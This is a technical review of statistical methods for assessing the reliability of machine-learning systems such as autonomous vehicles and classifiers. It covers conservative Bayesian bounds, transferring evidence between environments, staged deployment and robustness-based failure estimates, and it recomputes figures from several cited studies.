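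Four of the 50,000 decisions in the synthetic log failed. With the beliefs used for Theorems 2 and 4 in the table, an assessor who knows only this total gets 99.9% confidence that λ is at most 6 × 10^-4. Knowing that there were two failures of each type gives the same figure. A split of three and one gives 99.8%, but if all four were of the same type, the guaranteed confidence would be only 24%. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest, which here is 24%. If the log had recorded the two failures of each type, the assessor could have claimed 99.9%.

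Failure types also matter because their consequences differ. If a miss causes ten times the loss of a false alarm, a monitor whose failures are all misses, with λ = 10^-4, has the same expected loss as one whose failures are all false alarms, with λ = 10^-3. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, proves that among classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable are those whose failures are all of the type with the largest loss. Comparing such classifiers by a bound on λ alone would therefore favour the ones with the most harmful failures.

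### Was braking necessary?

To classify a monitor's decision, analysts must know what the monitor should have done. If it allows a manoeuvre and nothing else intervenes, they can see what happened next. If it brakes and the car stops safely, the outcome does not show whether the car would otherwise have collided. Analysts then have to simulate the drive without braking, including how other road users would have reacted, so the label they assign depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem, but their theorems treat every label as correct.

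Errors in these labels can outnumber the recorded failures. Suppose the monitor intervened 500 times in the 50,000 decisions, and analysts judged 498 of the interventions necessary. If 1% of those judgements are wrong, there were about five more false alarms, making nine failures instead of four. The guaranteed confidence in the claim of 6 × 10^-4 then falls from 99.9% to almost zero. Much of this drop comes from the very low lower limit in the prior. The classical 99% bound rises only from 2.3 × 10^-4 to 3.8 × 10^-4, which would still support the claim.

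If only a few interventions are disputed, an assessor could again calculate the result for every plausible set of labels and use the lowest. But with hundreds of doubtful labels, the lowest result would rarely support a useful claim.

Misses can be even harder to find, as Salako notes for cybersecurity and medical diagnosis. A pedestrian whom the monitor missed may step back from the road, leaving nothing in the log to prompt a review. If the labelling method never recognises a certain kind of failure, that kind will be absent from the record, however often it occurs. Salako and Zhao give undetected failures as one reason an unreliable system can appear to pass test after test.

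## Carrying evidence to a new environment or a wider deployment

Even correct records and independent tests describe only the environment in which the system ran. Suppose a vehicle has driven for a year in city A without an accident, and its developer wants to start a service in city B. IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so the year in A would not count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, object that this is too strict, because small changes rarely ruin reliability. Counting every mile in A as a mile in B would be too generous. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the year in A partial credit, based on the assessor's probability φ that the system's failure probability is no higher in B than in A.

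### The no-worse-than belief

Regulators already use this kind of reasoning informally. In the United States, the simplified approval route for medical devices requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that nobody seemed to have stated such beliefs formally, and wrote them as

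P(λ_B ≤ λ_A) = φ

They consider new software that replaces old software in the same environment, but the same mathematics applies when one system moves to a new environment.

This belief alone does little to limit how bad B could be. Suppose an assessor knows that λ_A is exactly 10^-4 and is 99% sure that B is no worse. In the remaining 1%, B could fail on every input, so the expected value of λ_B could be as high as 0.99 × 10^-4 + 0.01, or about 1%.

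An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A still cannot use the distribution of λ_A as the prior for λ_B. Littlewood and colleagues show that this gives optimistic predictions once B has passed some tests. For example, suppose A is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one input in 100. B is perfect whenever A is, and otherwise fails on one input in 1,000. B then passes 1,000 tests. With A's distribution as the prior, the expected λ_B is about 4 × 10^-7, because a system that fails on one input in 100 would almost never pass all 1,000 tests. The correct value is 2.7 × 10^-4, because any faults in B are harder to find than A's, and a system that fails on one input in 1,000 passes all the tests 37% of the time.

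### The worst prior for two environments

Zhao and colleagues combine φ with the beliefs from the single-environment theorem. The assessor is sure with probability θ that λ_A is at most the goal ε, and with probability φ that λ_B is no higher than λ_A. Both failure probabilities have a tiny lower limit l. The vehicle then drives n_A miles in A and n_B miles in B without a failure. The prior that gives the least confidence in λ_B ≤ q has three points:

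- With probability 1−θ, the vehicle misses its goal in A, and both failure probabilities are just above q.
- With probability 1−φ, B is worse than A. The vehicle is almost perfect in A, with λ_A = l, but λ_B is just above q.
- With the remaining probability, φ+θ−1, both failure probabilities equal ε.

The two doubts never overlap in this prior, so together they remove as much support as possible from the claim. Only the third point supports it. After the clean miles, the lowest confidence in the claim is

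C = G / [G + (1−θ)(1−q)^(n_A+n_B) + (1−φ)(1−l)^(n_A) · (1−q)^(n_B)]

where G = (φ+θ−1)(1−ε)^(n_A+n_B). If φ is no greater than 1−θ, the guarantee is zero.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to their earlier claim that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, keeping the same goal and lower limit and setting θ = 0.9. The table shows how many fatality-free miles the formula requires in B for 95% confidence.

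| Fatality-free miles in A | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 0 | 867 million | 1.2 billion |

If φ is 1, miles in A count fully as miles in B, so the 69 million miles needed for a claim about A are also enough for B. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles in B. If φ is 0.8, B needs 177 million miles, which Zhao and colleagues round to about 170 million.

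That is far more than the 69 million miles that a new assessment with θ = 0.9 would require, but the 90% confidence was about A. For B, the two beliefs guarantee only φ+θ−1, or 70%. An assessment that starts from 70% without any miles in A requires 194 million, so the record from A saves only 17 million miles. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its goal in B could disregard A and require 69 million.

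### When a record is too good to be true

In the last column of the table, the testing required for B falls until the vehicle has driven about 360 million miles in A, then rises. With φ = 0.99, B needs no testing when the vehicle has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles in A. Beyond that, the requirement also rises.

Under the worst prior, the first clean miles in A mostly lower the probability of the point where the vehicle is bad in both cities, and this raises confidence in B. Once that probability is almost zero, further clean miles help to distinguish between the other two points. A vehicle exactly at its goal in A would cause about 11 deaths in 100 billion miles, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence that the vehicle is better than its goal there. The only point where it is better is the one where B is unsafe, so confidence in B falls.

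Few assessors would believe that a vehicle is unsafe in B because it is nearly perfect in A, but their stated beliefs don't rule it out. The problem appears when n_A is large compared with 1/ε. This takes many billions of miles for fatal accidents, but only tens of thousands of inputs for a classifier with a goal of 10^-4.

### Grounds for expecting no harm

Whether this pessimism is reasonable depends on why the assessor expects B to be no worse. Salako and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence and show that they support different mathematical statements.

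In one case, developers replace a system with another built by better methods. Experience may show that systems built by the new methods are usually better, but this one could be unusually poor, or the old one unusually good. In another case, engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system should then fail only on inputs where the old one also failed, so λ_B is no higher than λ_A, whatever λ_A is. Some doubt remains because additions occasionally cause failures of their own.

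Stress testing can support an equally strong statement. If difficult inputs are more common in test environment A than in B, and each type of input has the same failure probability in both, then λ_B cannot exceed λ_A. But the testers have to know which types are difficult for this system. If they know only that such inputs have tended to be difficult for earlier systems, they can conclude only that the expected value of λ_B is no higher than that of λ_A, which does not give them a value for φ.

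Salako and colleagues also let the assessor state the same prior confidence θ for both environments. If φ is greater than θ, the worst prior has four points. Both failure probabilities equal ε with probability φ+θ−1, and both are just above q with probability φ−θ. With probability 1−φ, the system is nearly perfect in A but has a failure probability just above q in B. With the remaining probability, also 1−φ, it always fails in A but meets the goal in B.

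Confidence in B falls after the first success in A and recovers only after many more. The first success rules out a system that always fails in A, and that was a case in which B was good. Success in A helps only by making it less likely that both are bad, a case with probability φ−θ. If φ is no greater than θ, that case disappears and a failure-free record in A cannot raise the guarantee.

In one of their examples, q is 10^-8, ε is 10^-10, θ is 0.9 and φ is 0.95. With no miles in B, confidence peaks at about 94% after 460 million clean miles in A and then declines, so reaching 95% requires some driving in B.

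Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove both effects with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that B is no worse with probability φ whatever the true value of λ_A. An added safety monitor can justify this, but a general record of better development methods cannot. As the clean record in A grows, the lowest confidence in B then approaches

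φ(1−ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1−ε)^(n_B) + (1−φ)(1−q)^(n_B)]

This is the single-environment formula with φ in place of θ. A very long record in A can raise the starting confidence for B from θ to at most φ. The result is only a limit, so it does not give the confidence that a particular number of miles in A supports.

### Recomputing the seasonal study

In their August 2026 study of seasonal change, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the no-worse-than belief to a vehicle that stays in one city. Environment A is autumn and winter, and B is spring and summer. The goal is 10^-4 failures per scenario, and the claim for B is 10^-3. The assessor has 80% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal in each season (θ = 0.8) and 90% confidence that B is no worse than A (φ = 0.9). With 200 failure-free scenarios in B, they report that the lowest confidence in the claim is 0.844 with no scenarios in A and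 about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios in A. They also report that the 1,000 scenarios in A replace about 120 in B.

The study omits the proof of its theorem and refers to similar proofs in earlier papers. Its numbers are easy to check, however, because it presents them as lower bounds for every prior that meets the stated constraints. A single such prior that gives a lower value is enough to refute them. The four-point prior does so:

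| Prior probability | λ_A | λ_B | Chance of 1,000 clean scenarios in A and 200 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 0.887 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10^-4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 10^-3 | 0.819 |
| 0.1 | just above 10^-3 | the same as λ_A | 0.301 |

The first and third rows give an 80% probability that A meets the goal, and the first two give 80% for B. B is no worse than A in every row except the third, so φ is 0.9. The claim for B holds in the first two rows. After the clean scenarios, confidence in it is

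0.7 × 0.887 / (0.7 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.301) = 0.847

The formula that Salako and colleagues published for these constraints gives the same value. When A contains no scenarios, the second row still supports the claim, and the result is 0.827. Both reported figures are therefore too high.

| Failure-free scenarios in A (200 in B) | Reported confidence | Recomputed confidence |
|---|---|---|
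| 0 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| 1 | | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | | 0.755 |

The error is larger for 1,000 scenarios, where the remaining doubt is 15% instead of 10%. No number of clean scenarios in A could produce 0.899, because the recomputed confidence peaks at 0.858. The study also describes the benefit of A as levelling off, but under the study's constraints confidence eventually falls. The assessor needs about 380 clean scenarios in A to regain the confidence they had with none.

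The study's substitution figure is slightly too low. By the recomputed values, B needs about 1,730 failure-free scenarios to reach 95% confidence without evidence from A and about 1,570 with it, so 1,000 scenarios in A replace about 160 in B. But raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 by testing in B alone would take about 550 scenarios, so the study's figures are inconsistent with one another.

### Whether fewer adverse scenarios justify φ

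The study bases its φ of 0.9 on the share of adverse scenarios, which falls from 14% in A to 9% in B, but no calculation leads from these shares to 0.9. If adverse scenarios are harder for this vehicle, and each kind of scenario has the same failure probability in both seasons, then B is certainly no worse than A, whether the adverse share falls to 9% or only to 13.9%. The doubt in φ is about whether those two conditions hold, and the shares are not evidence for either.

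In the earlier example with these shares, the vehicle failed less often in summer than in winter. But if summer brings more cyclists and the failure rate in ordinary scenarios rises from 0.01% to 0.07%, the vehicle fails slightly more often in summer. The same happens if the adverse scenarios that remain in summer are harder, with a failure rate of 1.6% instead of 1%.

General knowledge that rain and darkness are difficult for vehicles supports only the weaker statement about expected values. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular vehicle handles rain very badly, which would make summer much safer, and a 90% chance that it handles summer glare slightly worse than rain. Its expected failure probability may well be lower in summer, but φ is only 10%.

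Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to base φ on their measure of how far two sets of scenarios differ. That distance shows how much the mix of scenarios has changed, but not whether the change makes failures more or less likely. Failure rates for each kind of scenario would be more useful. If they showed that this vehicle fails more often in adverse scenarios, and the assessor could defend the assumption that each rate stays the same, the evidence would support unconditional improvement. A very long clean record in A could then reduce the requirement in B from 1,730 scenarios to about 830.

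### Extending a deployment in stages

Operators can also limit how much they claim at once. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this explains how aircraft certification works. Certification requires that no catastrophic failure occur during the life of an aircraft type, which could mean 10^8 to 10^9 flights. Flight tests supply perhaps 1,000 flights, which cannot support a claim about the full lifetime. Together with confidence that the software is free of faults, however, they may support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet.

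Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly an operator can expand in this way. The assessor needs only a prior probability P₀ that the vehicle's self-driving functions will never cause an accident, so that λ = 0. After T trips without an accident, the probability that the next kT trips will also be accident-free is at least the smallest value of

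[P₀ + (1−P₀)u^(k+1)] / [P₀ + (1−P₀)u]

for any u between 0 and 1. Here u is the chance that a vehicle with faults would have completed the first T trips safely. The worst case is a vehicle good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon.

For 95% confidence, a P₀ of 0.5 supports a further period one fifth as long as the clean record, a P₀ of 0.82 supports one of equal length, and a P₀ of 0.92 supports one five times as long. Before the first trip, the guarantee is P₀, so the first stage relies entirely on prior confidence. The total risk over all later stages is also limited, because a vehicle with λ = 0 never fails. With P₀ = 0.92, the chance of any accident over the whole programme is at most 8%.

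A growing fleet uses up its permitted vehicle-months faster. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate at a restricted site, such as a mine, for 24 months. With P₀ = 0.92, these 120 vehicle-months support another 600, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If ten new vehicles start work every month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, they last more than 15 months.

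For cars on public roads, a substantial probability of λ = 0 is hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation for the earliest stage. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre and requires 90% confidence in each new period. The next period can then be three times the accident-free operation so far, so a test fleet could grow from one vehicle in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third. The resulting 13 vehicle-months would support 39 more, or just over four months for nine vehicles. At 10,000 kilometres per vehicle per month, the approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months, because the chance of an accident at the assumed rate is at most 1% up to then. A single accident invalidates the argument because it rules out λ = 0.

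The calculation also requires that the operational profile stay the same, which is difficult when a deployment expands. New stages often bring new districts, hours and weather as well as more vehicles. Bishop and colleagues warn that summer operation is not a suitable sample for winter, and that one test vehicle cannot cover all the regions where a future fleet will drive. A fault that appears only in snow leaves λ at zero throughout a summer pilot. Popov similarly argues that road tests on motorways in light traffic would make the vehicle look safer than it is elsewhere.

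An operator's summer record might support 95% confidence in the next stage if that stage is no harder than the last. If the assessor is only 90% sure that it is no harder, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 85%. Extending the summer pilot hardly helps, because the 10% doubt remains. The operator would need to run a few vehicles in winter first and count those trips as a new record.

Changes to the vehicle between stages cause the same problem. Bishop and colleagues noted that how well a safety monitor works depends on the vehicle it supervises, so a retrained driving network may make new mistakes that the old monitor does not catch. They suggested the no-worse-than methods for such changes but had not yet combined them with staged deployment. According to Salako and Muhammad, a 2024 study combined evidence from operation before a change with prior confidence that the system is free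 of faults, and found that the earlier record can strengthen claims when there is little data from after the change.

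## Combining local robustness with the operational profile

Conservative Bayesian claims start from a prior confidence θ, and assessors of neural networks have little evidence to base it on. Robustness testing, which checks how a model handles small changes to its inputs, may provide some. Testers can generate thousands of test cases from a single labelled image, but to estimate λ from the results, they must know the correct label of each changed image and how often such images occur in operation.

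### Robustness and astuteness

A model is robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change the output. For images, "small" usually means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than a radius ε. The images within that radius form a norm ball.

Robustness alone does not establish reliability. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image, which is perfectly robust but wrong about everything that isn't a dog. They therefore use astuteness, which is robustness measured against the true label. The astuteness of a region is the share of it that the model classifies correctly, weighted by how likely each input is in use, so it equals one minus the failure probability within the region.

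*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is astute at an image only if it classifies every point in the ball correctly. If it misclassifies one point in a million, it is not astute at that image, but its failure probability under the weighted definition is only 10^-6.

Research on robustness makes the same distinction. Adversarial robustness concerns whether any input in a ball changes the model's output, while probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave the output the same. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that probabilistic robustness is more useful for reliability because practical systems can tolerate some risk. This holds only if the changes are random, since an attacker who can calculate which pixels to change may find an input that the model gets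 wrong, however rare it is. Zhao's definition also compares the model's output with its own output for the original image, so the "dog" classifier would get a perfect score.

### Dividing the input space into cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) introduced a reliability model that combines astuteness with the operational profile, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images. The method has four steps.

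**1. Assessors divide the input space into cells** small enough for each to have a single correct label. They base the cell size on the smallest distance between images with different labels. Yang and colleagues measured this distance, counting only the pixel that differs most, and found 0.737 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Half this distance is called r. Two images in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart, so if ε is less than r, no ball contains two of the measured images with different labels.

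**2. Estimate each cell's share of use.** The operational share p_i is the kernel density estimate at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's volume.

**3. Assessors test inside each cell.** They draw n random points from the cell and estimate λ_i as the fraction misclassified. The variance of this estimate is λ_i(1−λ_i)/(n−1).

**4. Add up the cells.** If all the estimates are independent, the mean and variance of λ are

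E[λ] = Σ E[p_i] · E[λ_i]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λ_i]² · V[p_i] + E[p_i]² · V[λ_i] + V[p_i] · V[λ_i] )

and the upper bound is E[λ] + z · √V[λ], where z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

Step 3 requires a correct label for each cell. If all the data in a cell have the same label, assessors use that label. If the labels differ, the cell crosses a boundary between classes, and assessors assume that the model always fails there. Most cells contain no data. For each of these, Dong and colleagues classify random points in the cell with the model under test and take the most common output as the correct label.

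### The two-dimensional example

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on Siemens Mobility's *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*. The inputs are points in a unit square, each labelled red or green. Siemens asks for an upper bound on the probability of misclassification and an argument for every assumption behind it. The estimated separation between red and green points is 0.004013, so Dong and colleagues divide the unit square into 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004.

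| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate on test points | 1.80% |
| Average failure probability of the cells, unweighted | 0.298% |
| Average weighted by operational share, E[λ] | 0.489% |
| Upper bound at 97.5% confidence | 0.4899% |

The weighted average is higher than the unweighted one because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between red and green. That boundary runs through the middle of the square, where points are most common. If all cells had the same share of use, the two averages would be equal.

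The gap between these averages and the test error is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's robustness. But Siemens Mobility designed the task so that the data are correctly labelled, independent and representative of use, which makes the test error a direct estimate of λ. That estimate is 3.7 times the weighted average. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the test set was very small. With 500 test points, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.49% would make nine or more errors in only about one in 1,000 test sets.

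The labels for empty cells probably account for much of the gap. If the model is wrong on 80% of an empty cell, the majority vote selects the wrong label and the method records a failure probability of 20%. If the model is wrong everywhere in the cell, the method records zero. In a cell with only one true label, the vote can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it. The classifier's boundary is presumably slightly off from the true boundary in places, and empty cells that lie entirely between the two count as free of errors.

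Empty cells that the boundary crosses have the opposite effect. Even a perfect classifier gives two different outputs in such a cell, and the method counts the less common one as an error. If the boundary crossed 750 empty cells and the less common output covered a quarter of each on average, this alone would produce an unweighted average of 0.3%. The reported 0.298% may therefore depend more on the length of the boundary than on the classifier's mistakes.

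### Whether to trust the narrow bound

The upper bound is 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. Dong and colleagues list the variance as 0.000004, but their formula uses its square root, which would give a bound of 0.88%. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

That is the more plausible reading. An unweighted average of 0.298% is equivalent to 186 cells that always fail, which together make up 0.489% of use. If the errors in the cells' shares were independent, they would mostly cancel. Even if each share's standard error were as large as the share itself, the standard deviation of the total would be about 0.04 percentage points, while a variance of 0.000004 implies a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

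However, the errors in the cells' shares are not independent. The kernel bandwidth is wide, so a density estimate that is too low in one cell near the boundary is also too low in the neighbouring cells. An error of 15% in that area would change the estimate of λ by 0.07 percentage points, about 90 times the margin in the published bound. Smoothing also flattens the peak in the middle of the square, which would make the estimated share of the most error-prone cells too low.

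The bound of 0.4899% therefore deserves little trust. It covers random error under the model's assumptions, and the test result suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

### Extension to images

Images have too many possible cells to test, so Dong and colleagues change three steps. They fit the density to short codes from an autoencoder instead of to pixels. They test only k randomly chosen norm balls, each centred on an image decoded from the code of a recorded image. They also replace simple random sampling inside each ball with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for rare events.

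Splitting starts with random images from the ball and scores each by how close the model comes to misclassifying it. It keeps the closest 10%, generates new images near them, and repeats until the images it keeps are misclassified. Each round lowers the estimated probability by a factor of ten, so 18 rounds can estimate a probability of around 10^-18, for which simple sampling would need more than 10^18 images. For one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 6 × 10^-19. This figure covers only random noise on that image, and other risks, such as the digit having the wrong label, are much more likely.

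Formal proofs would help little here. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a region with 90% of the ball's radius fills only 10^-36 of the ball's volume. If an assessor proved that region safe and counted the rest as failures, the estimated failure probability would still be practically 1.

The final estimate is a weighted average over the sampled balls, where w_i is the estimated density at ball i:

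E[λ] = Σ w_i · λ_i / Σ w_i

The next table shows the results for four models. In adversarial training, developers train the model on images altered to cause errors.

| Model | Ball radius | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.3 | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.1 | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 16.28% | 9.7% |

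For MNIST, the estimate for the normally trained model is about a fiftieth of the test error, although the unweighted average over the balls is higher than that error. The weights must therefore have caused the reduction, and they seem to count the operational profile twice. If the recorded images come from the profile, a random selection already contains common kinds of image more often than rare ones, and weighting by density favours the common kinds again.

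In the day and night camera example, 90% of images are day images, 10% are night images, and the true error rate is 0.59%. If both kinds take up equal volumes in the space of codes, double weighting gives each day image nine times the weight of a night image, and the estimate falls to 0.16%. The estimate is optimistic whenever the model fails more often on rare inputs, as most models probably do. Weighting all images equally would avoid this problem if the images came from the operational profile.

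The MNIST estimate used 70,000 balls, the size of the whole dataset, which includes 60,000 training images. The model's error rate on those images is only 0.51%, so including them probably lowers the estimate further.

The variance formula for images has a related fault. It divides by k−1 even when a few balls have most of the weight. If the effective sample size is 1% of k, the standard deviation it gives is about ten times too small.

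### Case studies with robots

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, gas tanks and other equipment. An object detector, YOLOv3, processes the vehicle's camera images. The researchers tested balls of radius 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but the detector's average precision on test images, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

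In a second study, a real ground robot recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and this time the estimates indicated that the training could harm reliability. A third study used CORONET, a decision tree that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 simple random samples, which supports the sampling calculation but not the assumptions about labels and use.

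None of the three compares an estimate with failures recorded in service. These early results show how to carry out the calculation but do not yet show that it predicts reliability.

### One correct label per cell

The separation between classes is measured only on the images in a dataset. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, so a sample tends to overestimate r. Yang and colleagues note that their measurements do not establish anything certain about the whole distribution. They had to remove three of 73,257 house-number images to get a separation of 0.094. One picture appeared twice with different labels, and keeping both copies would have made the separation zero.

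In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether small changes preserve the label. They altered 100 MNIST images by at most 0.3 per pixel, the radius Dong and colleagues use, and tried to turn each digit into another. People agreed on a new label for 21% of the images an algorithm had altered and 26% of those altered by hand. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

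A ball of radius 0.3 can therefore contain inputs with different correct labels. A model that gives the same output throughout such a ball is wrong on part of it, but the method counts no errors there, which makes the estimate optimistic. The effect is tiny with uniform random noise, because random changes almost never turn a 3 into a 5. It could be larger in real use, where people write digits that look like a mix of a 3 and a 5.

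### How inputs vary within a cell

Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs in a cell are equally likely. For CIFAR-10, this means adding independent random noise of up to 25 grey levels out of 255 to every colour value. Real cameras rarely produce that much noise. The assumption probably explains why the normally trained CIFAR-10 model has an estimated failure probability of 31.5% but a test error of 8.54%, and the estimate is likely to be too high.

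Which model looks better also depends on the noise. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error on CIFAR-10 but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. The normally trained model is more reliable if operational images resemble the test images, but the adversarially trained model is more reliable if they contain strong noise. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the noise before using the method to choose between them.

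The assumption can also be optimistic. Rain streaks or glare change many neighbouring pixels together, and a model that tolerates random noise may fail on them. Ordinary variation also tends to move an image out of its cell. If a pedestrian in a dark coat steps slightly to the side, pixels at the edge of the coat take on the colour of the road, and their values often change by more than 0.1. Testing the ball around the first image then provides no evidence about the second.

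### Use, labels and independence

The method also needs recorded data that follow the operational profile. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal numbers of images in each class, so the estimates are too low if difficult classes are more common in operation. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data, adding simulated inputs or updating the profile during operation. They say this step needs no manual labels.

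The method is most clearly optimistic in how it labels empty cells. Dong and colleagues assume that the model is more accurate than random guessing in every cell, which guarantees a correct majority vote only when there are two classes. With ten classes, a model that is right on 30% of a cell does better than guessing, but the vote selects the wrong label if the model gives the same wrong output on the other 70%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in regions where the model performs very badly, which matter most for λ, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

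Assuming that the estimates are independent makes the bound too narrow. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify but keep it to make the mathematics tractable. The approximation inside each cell can also understate uncertainty. If all 1,000 random points in a cell are classified correctly, the formula gives a failure probability of zero with no variance, although the exact 95% upper bound is 0.3%. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) warns that approximations can miss critical inputs and overestimate robustness, and it uses an exact binomial test instead.

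### The safety argument

Dong and colleagues present their method as part of a template for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Engineers replace this claim with a list of safety requirements derived from a study of possible hazards. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine into an accident, and use it to work out the highest acceptable λ for the classifier. In the underwater study, one branch of the tree leads from a misclassified object to the vehicle no longer keeping a safe distance from the equipment.

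The template divides object detection into four functions: classifying an object when it first appears, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it. Only the argument for classification is complete. It counts only the first image of each object as an input, so that successive images can be treated as independent. The claim that λ is below the limit rests on the four steps of the cell method, and each assumption appears as a separate claim that needs evidence.

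This structure makes it easy to see which evidence is missing, but doesn't provide that evidence. The underwater study doesn't set a numerical safety target either. Dong and colleagues would base one on how well human divers and remote operators perform, but found that performance data might be lacking.

### Later work

Zhao's 2025 review lists 15 papers that estimate probabilistic robustness or related quantities. Nearly all of them deal with image classification, and the review lists only the two versions of the cell model as using an operational profile. The open problems Zhao names include how to turn such estimates into claims about whole systems and the lack of complete case studies. There was also no benchmark at the time, but *PRBench* (2025) has since introduced a standardised one.

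Many robustness scores still do not weight each change by how often it occurs. *TestifAI* (2026), for example, defines aggregate robustness as the plain average over all tests, so for a fixed roadside camera, a rotation that never occurs would count as much as a common change in brightness. Other researchers use the operational profile without the cells, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) does for language models.

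### From a cell estimate to prior confidence

Dong and colleagues intend their method to supply the prior knowledge that Bayesian assessments need. The method gives a mean and variance for λ, and in principle the probability that λ is at most the engineering goal ε is then the prior confidence θ. Salako and Muhammad need separate prior beliefs about false alarms and misses, which the cell method could provide by counting each kind of error in each cell.

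The two-dimensional example shows why an assessor can't yet take θ directly from the calculation. For a goal of 0.5%, θ is almost 100% if the listed 0.000004 is a standard deviation, but 52% if it is a variance. The test error of 1.80% suggests that the classifier misses the goal.

The assessor also has to allow for doubt about the assumptions. If each of the five main assumptions independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is only a 59% chance that all five hold. An assessor who claims nothing when any of them fails could not defend a θ above 59%, however precise the estimate.

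A record of how often the method's past bounds held would provide better support. Developers could apply the method to many classifiers, then compare each upper bound with the failure rate on new labelled inputs from operation that were not used to fit the profile or label the cells. If the bounds held about as often as their stated confidence, an assessor could base θ on that record.

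## Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a system is in service, developers may have millions of operational inputs but no labels for them, or labels that arrive months late. Several methods estimate the error rate from these inputs and the model's outputs. On some benchmarks their estimates are within one or two percentage points of the true error rate, but each method assumes something about the missing labels that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

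### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose the roadside camera moves to a new site, where 5% of its images show a dark upright shape at the kerb. The test set contained no such shapes. The classifier reports no pedestrian in any of these images, and it is wrong on 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.95% if the shapes are bollards and 5.95% if they are people in dark coats. The images are identical pixel for pixel in both cases, so the outputs of this classifier, or of any other model, are also the same.

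An estimator that uses only these images and the old labelled test set therefore returns the same number in both worlds, and that number is wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points in one of them. Partly randomizing the estimate doesn't help, because its distribution is the same in both worlds. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help either. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains for a related problem, more images describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which labels belong to them.

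Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled test distribution and the distribution of operational inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in operation only if one's assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and they can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

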